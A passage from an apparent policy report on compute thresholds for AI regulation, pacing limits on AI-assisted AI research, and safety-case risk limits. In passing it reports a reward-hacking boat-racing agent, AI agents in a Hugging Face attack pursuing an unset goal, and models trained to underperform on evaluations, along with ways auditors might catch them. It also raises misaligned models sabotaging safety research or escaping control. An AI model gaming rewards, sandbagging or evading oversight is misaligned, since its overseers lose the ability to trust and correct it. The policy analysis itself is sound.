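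Ho acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, and benchmarks go out of use too quickly to show a long trend. One common method picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fits a line through them, often with only a handful of points. It has produced estimates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Ho also accepts a criticism of one of his papers, which assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the rate could be as much as nine times slower. He still thinks "several times per year" is a fair reading, because different methods support it and individual cases fit. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

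MIRI's figure measures catch-up, which is how fast others reduce the compute needed to match a level somebody has already reached. Some of that reduction comes from distillation. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the compute. If everyone obeyed a cap, followers would have no model above it to learn from, and the compute needed for entirely new abilities would probably fall more slowly than the catch-up rate.

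Some of the efficiency gains may also depend on training runs getting larger. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. In the experiments Ho describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a cap that stops training runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it.

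Relying on this would be unwise. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, and the conclusion extrapolates from them to 10^23. Ho also points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more work into the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-5 may have been under the American line.

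Under these two trends, a single number soon cannot mark both the largest training runs and the compute needed for a dangerous ability. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations is both the largest of its day and the first with some dangerous ability. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year, then two years later the largest run uses 2.5 × 10^27 operations and the ability needs only 1.1 × 10^25, a 225-fold gap. The threshold for a duty to report should rise with the largest runs if the duty is meant to inform the government of what is new, but a cap meant to prevent a particular danger should fall with the compute needed to produce it, unless society has found a defence in the meantime.

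Lowering the number eventually stops working. As *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, dangerous models would eventually need so little compute that people could train them on small, unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer chip were enough, no compute limit would be workable.

### How many models will cross the lines

Kumar, of the University of Edinburgh, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast how many released models will exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They began with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. To get that rate, they averaged two figures, giving the lower one three times the weight. Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, and another forecaster, who studied chip supply and demand, arrived at 3.4-fold.

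They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided it among models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the training compute. The results depend heavily on the size of the largest run, because a larger one leaves less compute for other models, so they let its share vary between 5% and 50%. They ran the projection 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median number of models at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

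| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of new models crossing each threshold grows every year. On the median figures, 17 cross 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. An agency that only files reports can handle that growth, but one that has to examine a safety case for each model would need about twice as many examiners in 2028 as in 2026.

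When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data from those years. They also acknowledge that some of their assumptions rest on only six data points. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 is a better check. It has 33 models above 10^25, about halfway between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. It put only two models above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

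Epoch AI's own forecast is similar, at about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slow-growth scenario and 80 in its fast-growth scenario. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is close to the 2.25-fold growth in available computing power behind the lower of Kumar and Manning's two figures, so their forecast still looks reasonable.

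These counts don't match the set of models that the law covers, because they leave out models that companies never announce and include some that are available only in China. Outsiders are also becoming less able to count models. Epoch AI could give no training compute figure for eight of the 33 models, and its estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that wants to know how many models exceed its threshold will have to require developers to report them.

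### A line that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also looked at thresholds set relative to the largest model so far. A regulator could announce that for the next three months its rules apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. On their median forecast, such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. A drafter could instead fix the number of models covered by applying the rules only to the largest few. Epoch AI does this in its database, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

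A steady workload helps an agency with a fixed budget, and nobody has to amend the law as spending grows. But one company can raise the line for everybody. Before xAI's Grok-3, the largest released model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so a line at a tenth of the largest would have stood at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26, so its release would have raised the line ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on the list with a compute estimate, only six reach the higher line. The other 19 fall below it, although Grok-3's release did not make them any safer.

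A relative line rises while the compute needed for any given danger falls, which makes the efficiency problem worse. It also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which companies tend to keep secret. It is even less suitable as a cap, because companies could raise it by training larger models. If each company could train a model up to twice the size of the largest so far, four successive runs at the limit would raise it sixteenfold. A relative line therefore suits a reporting duty meant to track the frontier, but a cap needs an absolute number.

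### When a number stops serving its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls what happens to such rules "governance misspecification", which occurs when a rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research. In a 2016 example, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points. It learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

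American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in a similar way. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, so it restricted exports of machines above a certain speed. In 1991 the limit was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and foreign manufacturers sold them freely. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000.

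That is a 436-fold increase in nine years, or roughly a doubling every year. AI training compute, which increases fivefold a year, grows by the same factor in less than four years.

Raising the limit dealt with only half of the problem. By the late 1990s, anyone could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The rule was blocking harmless sales and missing the computing power it was meant to control. No number could have fixed that, because the speed of a single machine no longer had much to do with the danger, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

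A fixed limit on training compute starts to cover harmless models as computing gets cheaper and to miss dangerous ones as methods improve. The article recommends that lawmakers state in the law what the proxy is for, require frequent reviews, and let agencies change the rule quickly. It warns that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

### Four ways to revise the number

| Rule | Who changes the number | Direction | Timing |
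|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years, then 180 days' notice |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | "When necessary" |
| S. 2938 | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy | Up or down, or a new definition | None set |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Advice every year |

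The FRONTIER Act's clause is the most detailed, but it contradicts itself. The Under Secretary must set the line at the level best calculated to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", among other things. This is a good statement of purpose, and advances in algorithmic efficiency are the main reason to lower a line. But the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the number, not reduce it. The review held every two years likewise covers only whether "an increase is warranted". An official who found that 3 × 10^25 operations were now enough for a dangerous model could publish the finding but could not lower the line to match.

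The clause works against growth in spending, but slowly. An official who waited for the scheduled review would need two years, plus time for public comments and another 180 days. At the recent pace, the largest training runs grow more than fiftyfold in two and a half years. The delay is tolerable because its main effect is some unnecessary reports.

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make it necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that take effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. It can raise or lower the threshold, and in the meantime it can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. On paper, this is the only one of the four clauses that lets a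 regulator deal with both problems without going back to the legislature. However, the text sets no review date and leaves the Commission to judge what is necessary.

The Commission has not yet used this power, despite a long dispute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, for the legal news service MLex, that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a mechanism for companies to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the criteria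 for systemic risk, which matter most for models that the threshold misses.

By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the rules for general-purpose models continue on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. As of early December 2026, the Commission is still enforcing a threshold from 2023 and has not announced whether it will change or keep it.

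S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers. The proposal could raise or lower the compute threshold, or replace compute with another measure. It would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires a vote in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature. Congress can already change any law that way, so the clause adds little except a well-researched draft. The Secretary's plan for permanent oversight, updated every year, would also have to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, but Congress would not have to act on it.

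California has a similar arrangement. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the first recommendations are unlikely to change the threshold before 2028. If Ho's best guess is right, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen another tenfold by then.

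In these cases, most of the pressure has been to raise the limit. Companies just above it know that it affects them and what it costs them, and they can lobby for relief. Nobody has the same interest in lowering it, because the people who might be harmed by a model the limit misses do not know they are at risk. A clause that allows the limit to be raised or lowered may therefore be used only to raise it.

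### A revision clause for a cap

A drafter can correct for this by making the cap slower to raise than to lower. Raising it can wait for a review, public comments and a notice period, since the harm from delay is that a useful model arrives late. Lowering it has to be quick, because under a 180-day notice period a company could complete two 64-day training runs at the old limit after learning that the limit was too high.

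American agencies can move much faster when they want to. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded by altering its chips to fall just outside the rule. The department took until 17 October 2023 to announce a new rule that covered the altered chips, but it then waived the usual 30-day wait and put the rule into force in less than a week.

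The official also needs a reason to lower the cap other than estimates of efficiency, which are far too uncertain to write into a formula. Each year, outside evaluators could test the strongest models trained just under the cap for the abilities that the cap is meant to prevent. If a model had one of these abilities, the official would have to set the cap well below that model's compute or publish reasons for not doing so. This method would lower the cap only after somebody had built a dangerous model, so the initial cap should include a safety margin.

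Finally, the clause has to specify what happens if the official does nothing. Under the 2023 scheme whose thresholds rise slightly every day, the limit loosens by default. A cap that fell threefold a year unless the official decided otherwise would instead tighten by default, going from 10^26 to 10^24 in a little over four years. If methods improved more slowly than that, the cap would eventually forbid models that are safe today. Developers would then have a strong reason to bring evidence of their models' safety to the official, but they have no such reason if the cap stays fixed or rises.

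## Limits on how compute is used and on AI-assisted AI research

Suppose a company has 1 million chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation. It could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three days. A cap at that level would prevent any larger run, but the chips would be free for the rest of the year. The company could use them to run thousands of small experiments in search of better training methods, or to run copies of its newest model that write research code and suggest experiments. Several proposals from 2026 therefore restrict what a company does with its compute, or which models may help with its research.

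These proposals respond to a change in how companies develop AI. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to The Times of Israel's *A machine without a Sabbath*, they found that benchmark progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that the company's own AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the AI research threshold in its scaling policy. It based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on any model now in use.

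METR's evidence covers one company, and much of the detail is redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives a plausible range for the speed-up of 1.3 to 3. Experts disagreed about automated research at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some expected it to bring rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's finding supports the first group's view so far, but it does not show that the acceleration will continue. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan point out that a shortage of compute for experiments or diminishing returns to research could still slow progress. Skills that models learn on checkable problems, such as mathematics, may also fail to carry over to messier work.

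If experiments need a lot of compute, then limiting research compute should slow progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simple mathematical model of this idea. It measures AI by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a person. The model assumes that the time horizon grows with training compute and better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms takes experimental compute. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But the assumptions rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without more hardware. For anyone who fears that outcome, limiting compute may not be enough, and it also matters which models do the research.

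*how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* (June 2026) proposes a cap on a company's total research compute and a progressive tax on research below the cap. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes control, and the tax is for harms that build up gradually while society adapts. The proposal would keep a limit on single training runs only as a backstop against evasion.

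### A halt that leaves the chips running

The AI Futures Project published a fuller set of options in August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It recommends starting with the simplest, a temporary halt on improving frontier models, including models a company keeps internal. The government could impose the halt by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers. Companies could keep selling existing products. A company with 1 million chips but only enough customer demand to use 800,000 would have to leave the other 200,000 idle.

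A halt is relatively easy to check because auditors don't have to judge what any research is for. Any chip that isn't serving customers should be idle. A company could still weaken the halt by generating training data to use once training resumed. Its staff could also keep finding ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips would do more when research restarted.

The larger drawback is that safety research stops too, because some of it takes a great deal of compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt it, but an exemption would bring back the problem of telling safety research from other research. The project therefore treats the halt as a stopgap. It also estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the American frontier were halted, so the United States could not continue a halt alone for long without giving up its lead.

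Hardware could also help enforce a halt. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in producing chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers would instead make chips that can efficiently run existing models but not train new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. The new chips would make a secret training run much harder, but they would first have to be designed and produced, so they could not enforce a halt that started next month.

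### Dividing up a million chips

The AI Futures Project's next option lets training resume under two minimums on how a company uses its compute. The company would have to use about 70% to serve customers and about 25% for published safety research, though the safety minimum would start at around 5%. It could meet part of the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. The table applies these minimums to a company with 1 million chips, assuming the customer minimum is 70% from the start.

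| Use | Halt | 70% customers, 5% safety | 70% customers, 25% safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, or idle | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Anything else, including capability research | 0 | 250,000 | 50,000 |

Even the last column leaves enough compute for a frontier model. Fifty thousand chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days, as in the earlier example, but the company has none left during that time for private experiments or for AI systems that do capability research.

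A share also has to apply over a stated period. If the company only had to meet the minimums over a whole year, it could put all 1 million chips on one training run for 18 days, complete about 6 × 10^26 operations, and use the chips for customers and safety for the rest of the year. A monthly or weekly minimum would prevent this. The allowance for capability research also grows with the company. If the company used 500,000 chips for this research before the rule, the full minimums would cut that to 50,000, but doubling its total chips every year would bring it back to 500,000 in a little over three years. An absolute cap on research compute would not grow with the company, although it would become less effective as methods improved.

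Third-party auditors with extensive access to the company would check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that. The AI Futures Project thinks that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh. A company could cheat by selling inference to an outside firm, having that firm use it to generate and grade training data, and then buying the data back. It could also train on records of what its ordinary customers did. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or anything else they saved while serving customers.

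These bans would have a drawback, since companies learn a good deal from how people use their products. They also leave gaps. For example, the outside firm could send back advice about which training method worked best without sending any data. A drafter could close part of that gap by not counting inference sold to affiliates or to anyone doing AI research for the seller.

The government would check how well the minimums worked by measuring the capabilities of each company's models, including internal ones, and would adjust the shares accordingly. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs that it trained models to underperform.

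Its forecasting model assumes that the full minimums begin once AI can entirely take over software engineering. Capability research gets the remaining 5% of compute, and safety research is assumed to produce as many useful capability findings as another 5% would. Together, these are equivalent to 100,000 chips on capability research for the company in the table. The rule lengthens the path to more powerful systems, but in the model most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels. The AI Futures Project would prefer that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the available AI is more useful for solving safety problems.

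### Publication as a way to police safety research

The 25% minimum is useful only if companies spend it on safety. Suppose a team trains a model to follow complicated instructions more reliably. The model may be safer, and it will also sell better. Most research probably mixes safety and capability in this way, and the people who planned it know far more about its likely uses than an auditor does. A company could nearly always find a respectable way to describe capability research as safety work.

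The AI Futures Project's proposal would avoid this argument by requiring companies to publish the research they do with safety compute. If a company used $10 million of its safety compute to find a faster training method, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the method free. It would be better off using the compute for real safety research, which it has to pay for anyway. An auditor would then check whether the company published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

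If companies had to publish everything, they would not want to use their best models and production code in safety experiments, because competitors could read the code. They might study outdated systems instead. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish all results, but allow agreed exceptions for code that would reveal, for example, a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to withhold more, and the auditors would have to make sure that any capability progress was still made public. This brings back some judgement, but only in disputed cases.

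Publication weakens the motive for capability research, but a faster training method that one company publishes still speeds up every company, including those abroad. The safety minimum would therefore start at around 5%, small enough that little harm would follow even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The AI Futures Project also takes seriously an alternative in which the research stays private and auditors estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability findings in its frontier models. This would protect trade secrets better, but it would depend on a judgement that publication is meant to make unnecessary.

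### Keeping new models out of AI research

The third option, a substitute for compute shares, would let companies use an AI model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train new models of any size and sell them immediately.

The wait matters more when progress is fast. Fist and Khan report that the length of software tasks AI can handle has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the newest model could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the nine-month-old models a company would be restricted to. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to two months, the difference would be about 23-fold. The same pattern appears in the AI Futures Project's model, where progress is faster than under compute shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate research can therefore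 accept the rule more easily, because they would expect it to hardly slow anyone.

Making developers wait nine months before using a new model for AI research has another advantage over a compute limit. A badly aligned model could sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its aims, and the wait gives people time to find out whether the model is badly aligned. The public would also get new models before their developers could use them for research, whereas companies now use their best models internally for weeks or months before release.

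The rule would be hard to enforce because auditors would have to examine what a model did and decide whether it was helping with AI research. Writing a new training algorithm clearly counts and drafting a press release doesn't, but repairing software that both customers and researchers use is much harder to classify. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could settle such cases with practice. It would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies used them as loopholes. If the law also required companies to publish safety research, it could forbid them to do safety research with any compute other than what they use for the published work, so that they could not pass off private capability work as safety research.

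If a new model is on sale, a researcher could also use it through a personal account, or an outside contractor could use it on the company's behalf. The company's internal records would not show either use. The rule should therefore apply to the research itself, whoever runs the model, and should count generating training data as research assistance.

A drafter also has to define when a model finished training, because developers keep updating models after release. If updates did not restart the nine months, a company could turn an old, permitted model into a new one through a series of updates. But if every update did, a small security fix would put a harmless research tool out of use for nine months. A workable version would restart the period only after an update that improved the model's score on a set of AI research tasks by more than a stated amount.

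The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run limit on the risk each company creates to either the age rule or the compute shares, though it thinks such a limit would need more preparation.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei discussed pacing at greater length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the attack on Hugging Face a group of AI agents had pursued a goal nobody had set them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

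Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to study and align them. His essay did not call for a halt to training.

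His second essay, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles. Common Dreams (2026) gives the substance of each:

1. Companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
2. Outside bodies test the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
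4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement.
5. Companies have to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The speed limit is the most definite of the five. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. He wants to separate everyday uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a loop that people no longer understand.

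The wording needs work before it could go into a statute. A company might release ten models, each only slightly better than the last, and say that none had significantly greater capabilities. The rule also covers only work that enhances capabilities, so someone would have to distinguish that from safety work. A publication requirement would make the distinction less important, but Amodei's version doesn't include one.

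In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges. He assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

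### What Anthropic did voluntarily

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself, under which a new model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days, except on safety. The company also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety work was not far enough along by January. He also said that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

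Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Both assessments of the training delay can be right, because postponing a large model is expensive for the company, but its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use the improvements when training starts. If Lifland's model is even roughly correct, a law that only delayed training runs would slow AI very little, despite being very expensive for companies.

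The 14 days are also less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone. Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq earlier that month, and Global News attributes the gap partly to pressure from investors. A longer wait would also have given an advantage to competitors that had no such rule. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). A statute would remove this excuse among domestic companies by imposing the same wait on all of them.

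### Critics who want to stop

Representative Casar responded to Amodei's second essay the same night, writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointing to his bill with Sanders. Elsewhere he summed up his position as "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. Sanders argued that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, objected more specifically that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing Amodei proposed would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

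Lifland's figures support Yoon. A delay of two to five months would help if researchers were a few months from solving the main safety problems, but Lifland thinks they need many years. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. This is a harder line than his colleagues took jointly in August, when some of the team thought aggressive pacing should start at once and others expected little benefit from starting so early.

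Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can make it safe. He writes in his first essay that democracies acting alone can slow down only as much as their lead allows, a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute or on AI-assisted research would lose the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. That allows a wait longer than 90 days, but not the years that Lifland wants.

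The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, which the wording of a law can't settle. But a law could let the agency extend the wait from 90 days to nine months, or impose a temporary halt, without returning to Congress. Casar and Sanders would still find that too weak, because it leaves the decision to officials. Their objection would be reasonable if those officials answered to Trump. He rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

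### Critics who suspect the incumbents

Other opponents think the leading companies want rules that will protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then keep others out. He also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it off. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" and shutting China out.

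How far Le Pogam is right depends on the rule. A 70% customer minimum would be very hard on a new company that has chips but no product yet. Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue, could hardly have met it. Exempting companies below a certain number of chips would fix most of this, as long as the law counted affiliates' chips together. A waiting period would burden newcomers less and the leader most, because the leader has the newest models to hold back, while a company a year behind could do its research with older models that it is free to use.

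Le Pogam's worry about officials applies more strongly to rules that depend on their judgement. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute share applies equally to every frontier company, so a government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked. A corrupt official could still ignore a violation, but the company's excess use would be in the records. It is much harder to catch a corrupt official who judges one company's model too risky and another's acceptable.

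Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, likes much of the second essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in the essay. In passages quoted by thezvi, he says that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

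### Preparing now and acting later

The Institute for Progress is less sure that anyone should slow down yet. Better AI could bring new medicines and other large benefits, and badly designed regulation could do lasting damage. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes preparing at once but restricting research only if automation passes a threshold at which it is likely to pose severe risks. The government would then give companies incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

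They set five tests for any measure taken before then. It should:

- affect only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI;
- cost little, or be useful anyway, if the danger never appears;
- not disadvantage the more careful companies and countries;
- not create a regulator that a few companies could capture.

The full compute shares fail the third test, because a company would lose most of its research compute even if automated research proved harmless. A 5% minimum for published safety research would come much closer to passing. The AI Futures Project wants the government to try a minimum of 5% to 20% now, partly to learn how much publication works in practice.

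Most of the 23 recommendations build knowledge and capacity without restricting anyone. They range from helping society recover from AI-driven disruption to developing technology that would let distrustful countries check each other's compliance. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how far AI has automated their research, but would leave this voluntary. They want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish the principles they train their models to follow. Two bills already contain parts of this. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to provide confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially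 speed up AI development.

Waiting for a threshold is reasonable only if someone sets it in advance. Fist and colleagues say that policymakers should specify one, but they wrote three months before METR's findings and Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold. Neither created a legal duty to slow down. Congress could create one now. For example, it could require a 90-day wait and a 70% customer minimum to start within a month of an independent finding that AI had doubled the pace of progress at any frontier company. But METR's range for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so the company and a regulator could disagree about whether it had reached the trigger. Congress would have to specify whether to use the middle of the range or to start the wait once a doubling is merely plausible.

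## What a developer would have to show to exceed a limit

Most proposals for a compute cap let some developers exceed it, whether through a permit, a charter or the vote of an expert board. The drafter has to decide how much safety to demand and what a developer can offer as proof. These are separate choices, and officials who agree on one may disagree on the other. For example, they may agree to accept a one in 1,000 chance of disaster from a training run, yet disagree about whether a set of test results shows that the chance is that low.

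### How safe is safe enough

Engineers often set a fixed limit on the probability of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Two papers give example limits for AI, though neither recommends its figure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses one in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1% for the whole period in which a developer runs a system. It does recommend setting lower limits for worse outcomes, as civil aviation does.

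The AI Futures Project suggests a far looser limit, under which each company could create up to about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. Suppose three companies each create a 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the length of the group's own example. The chance of catastrophe over that period would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

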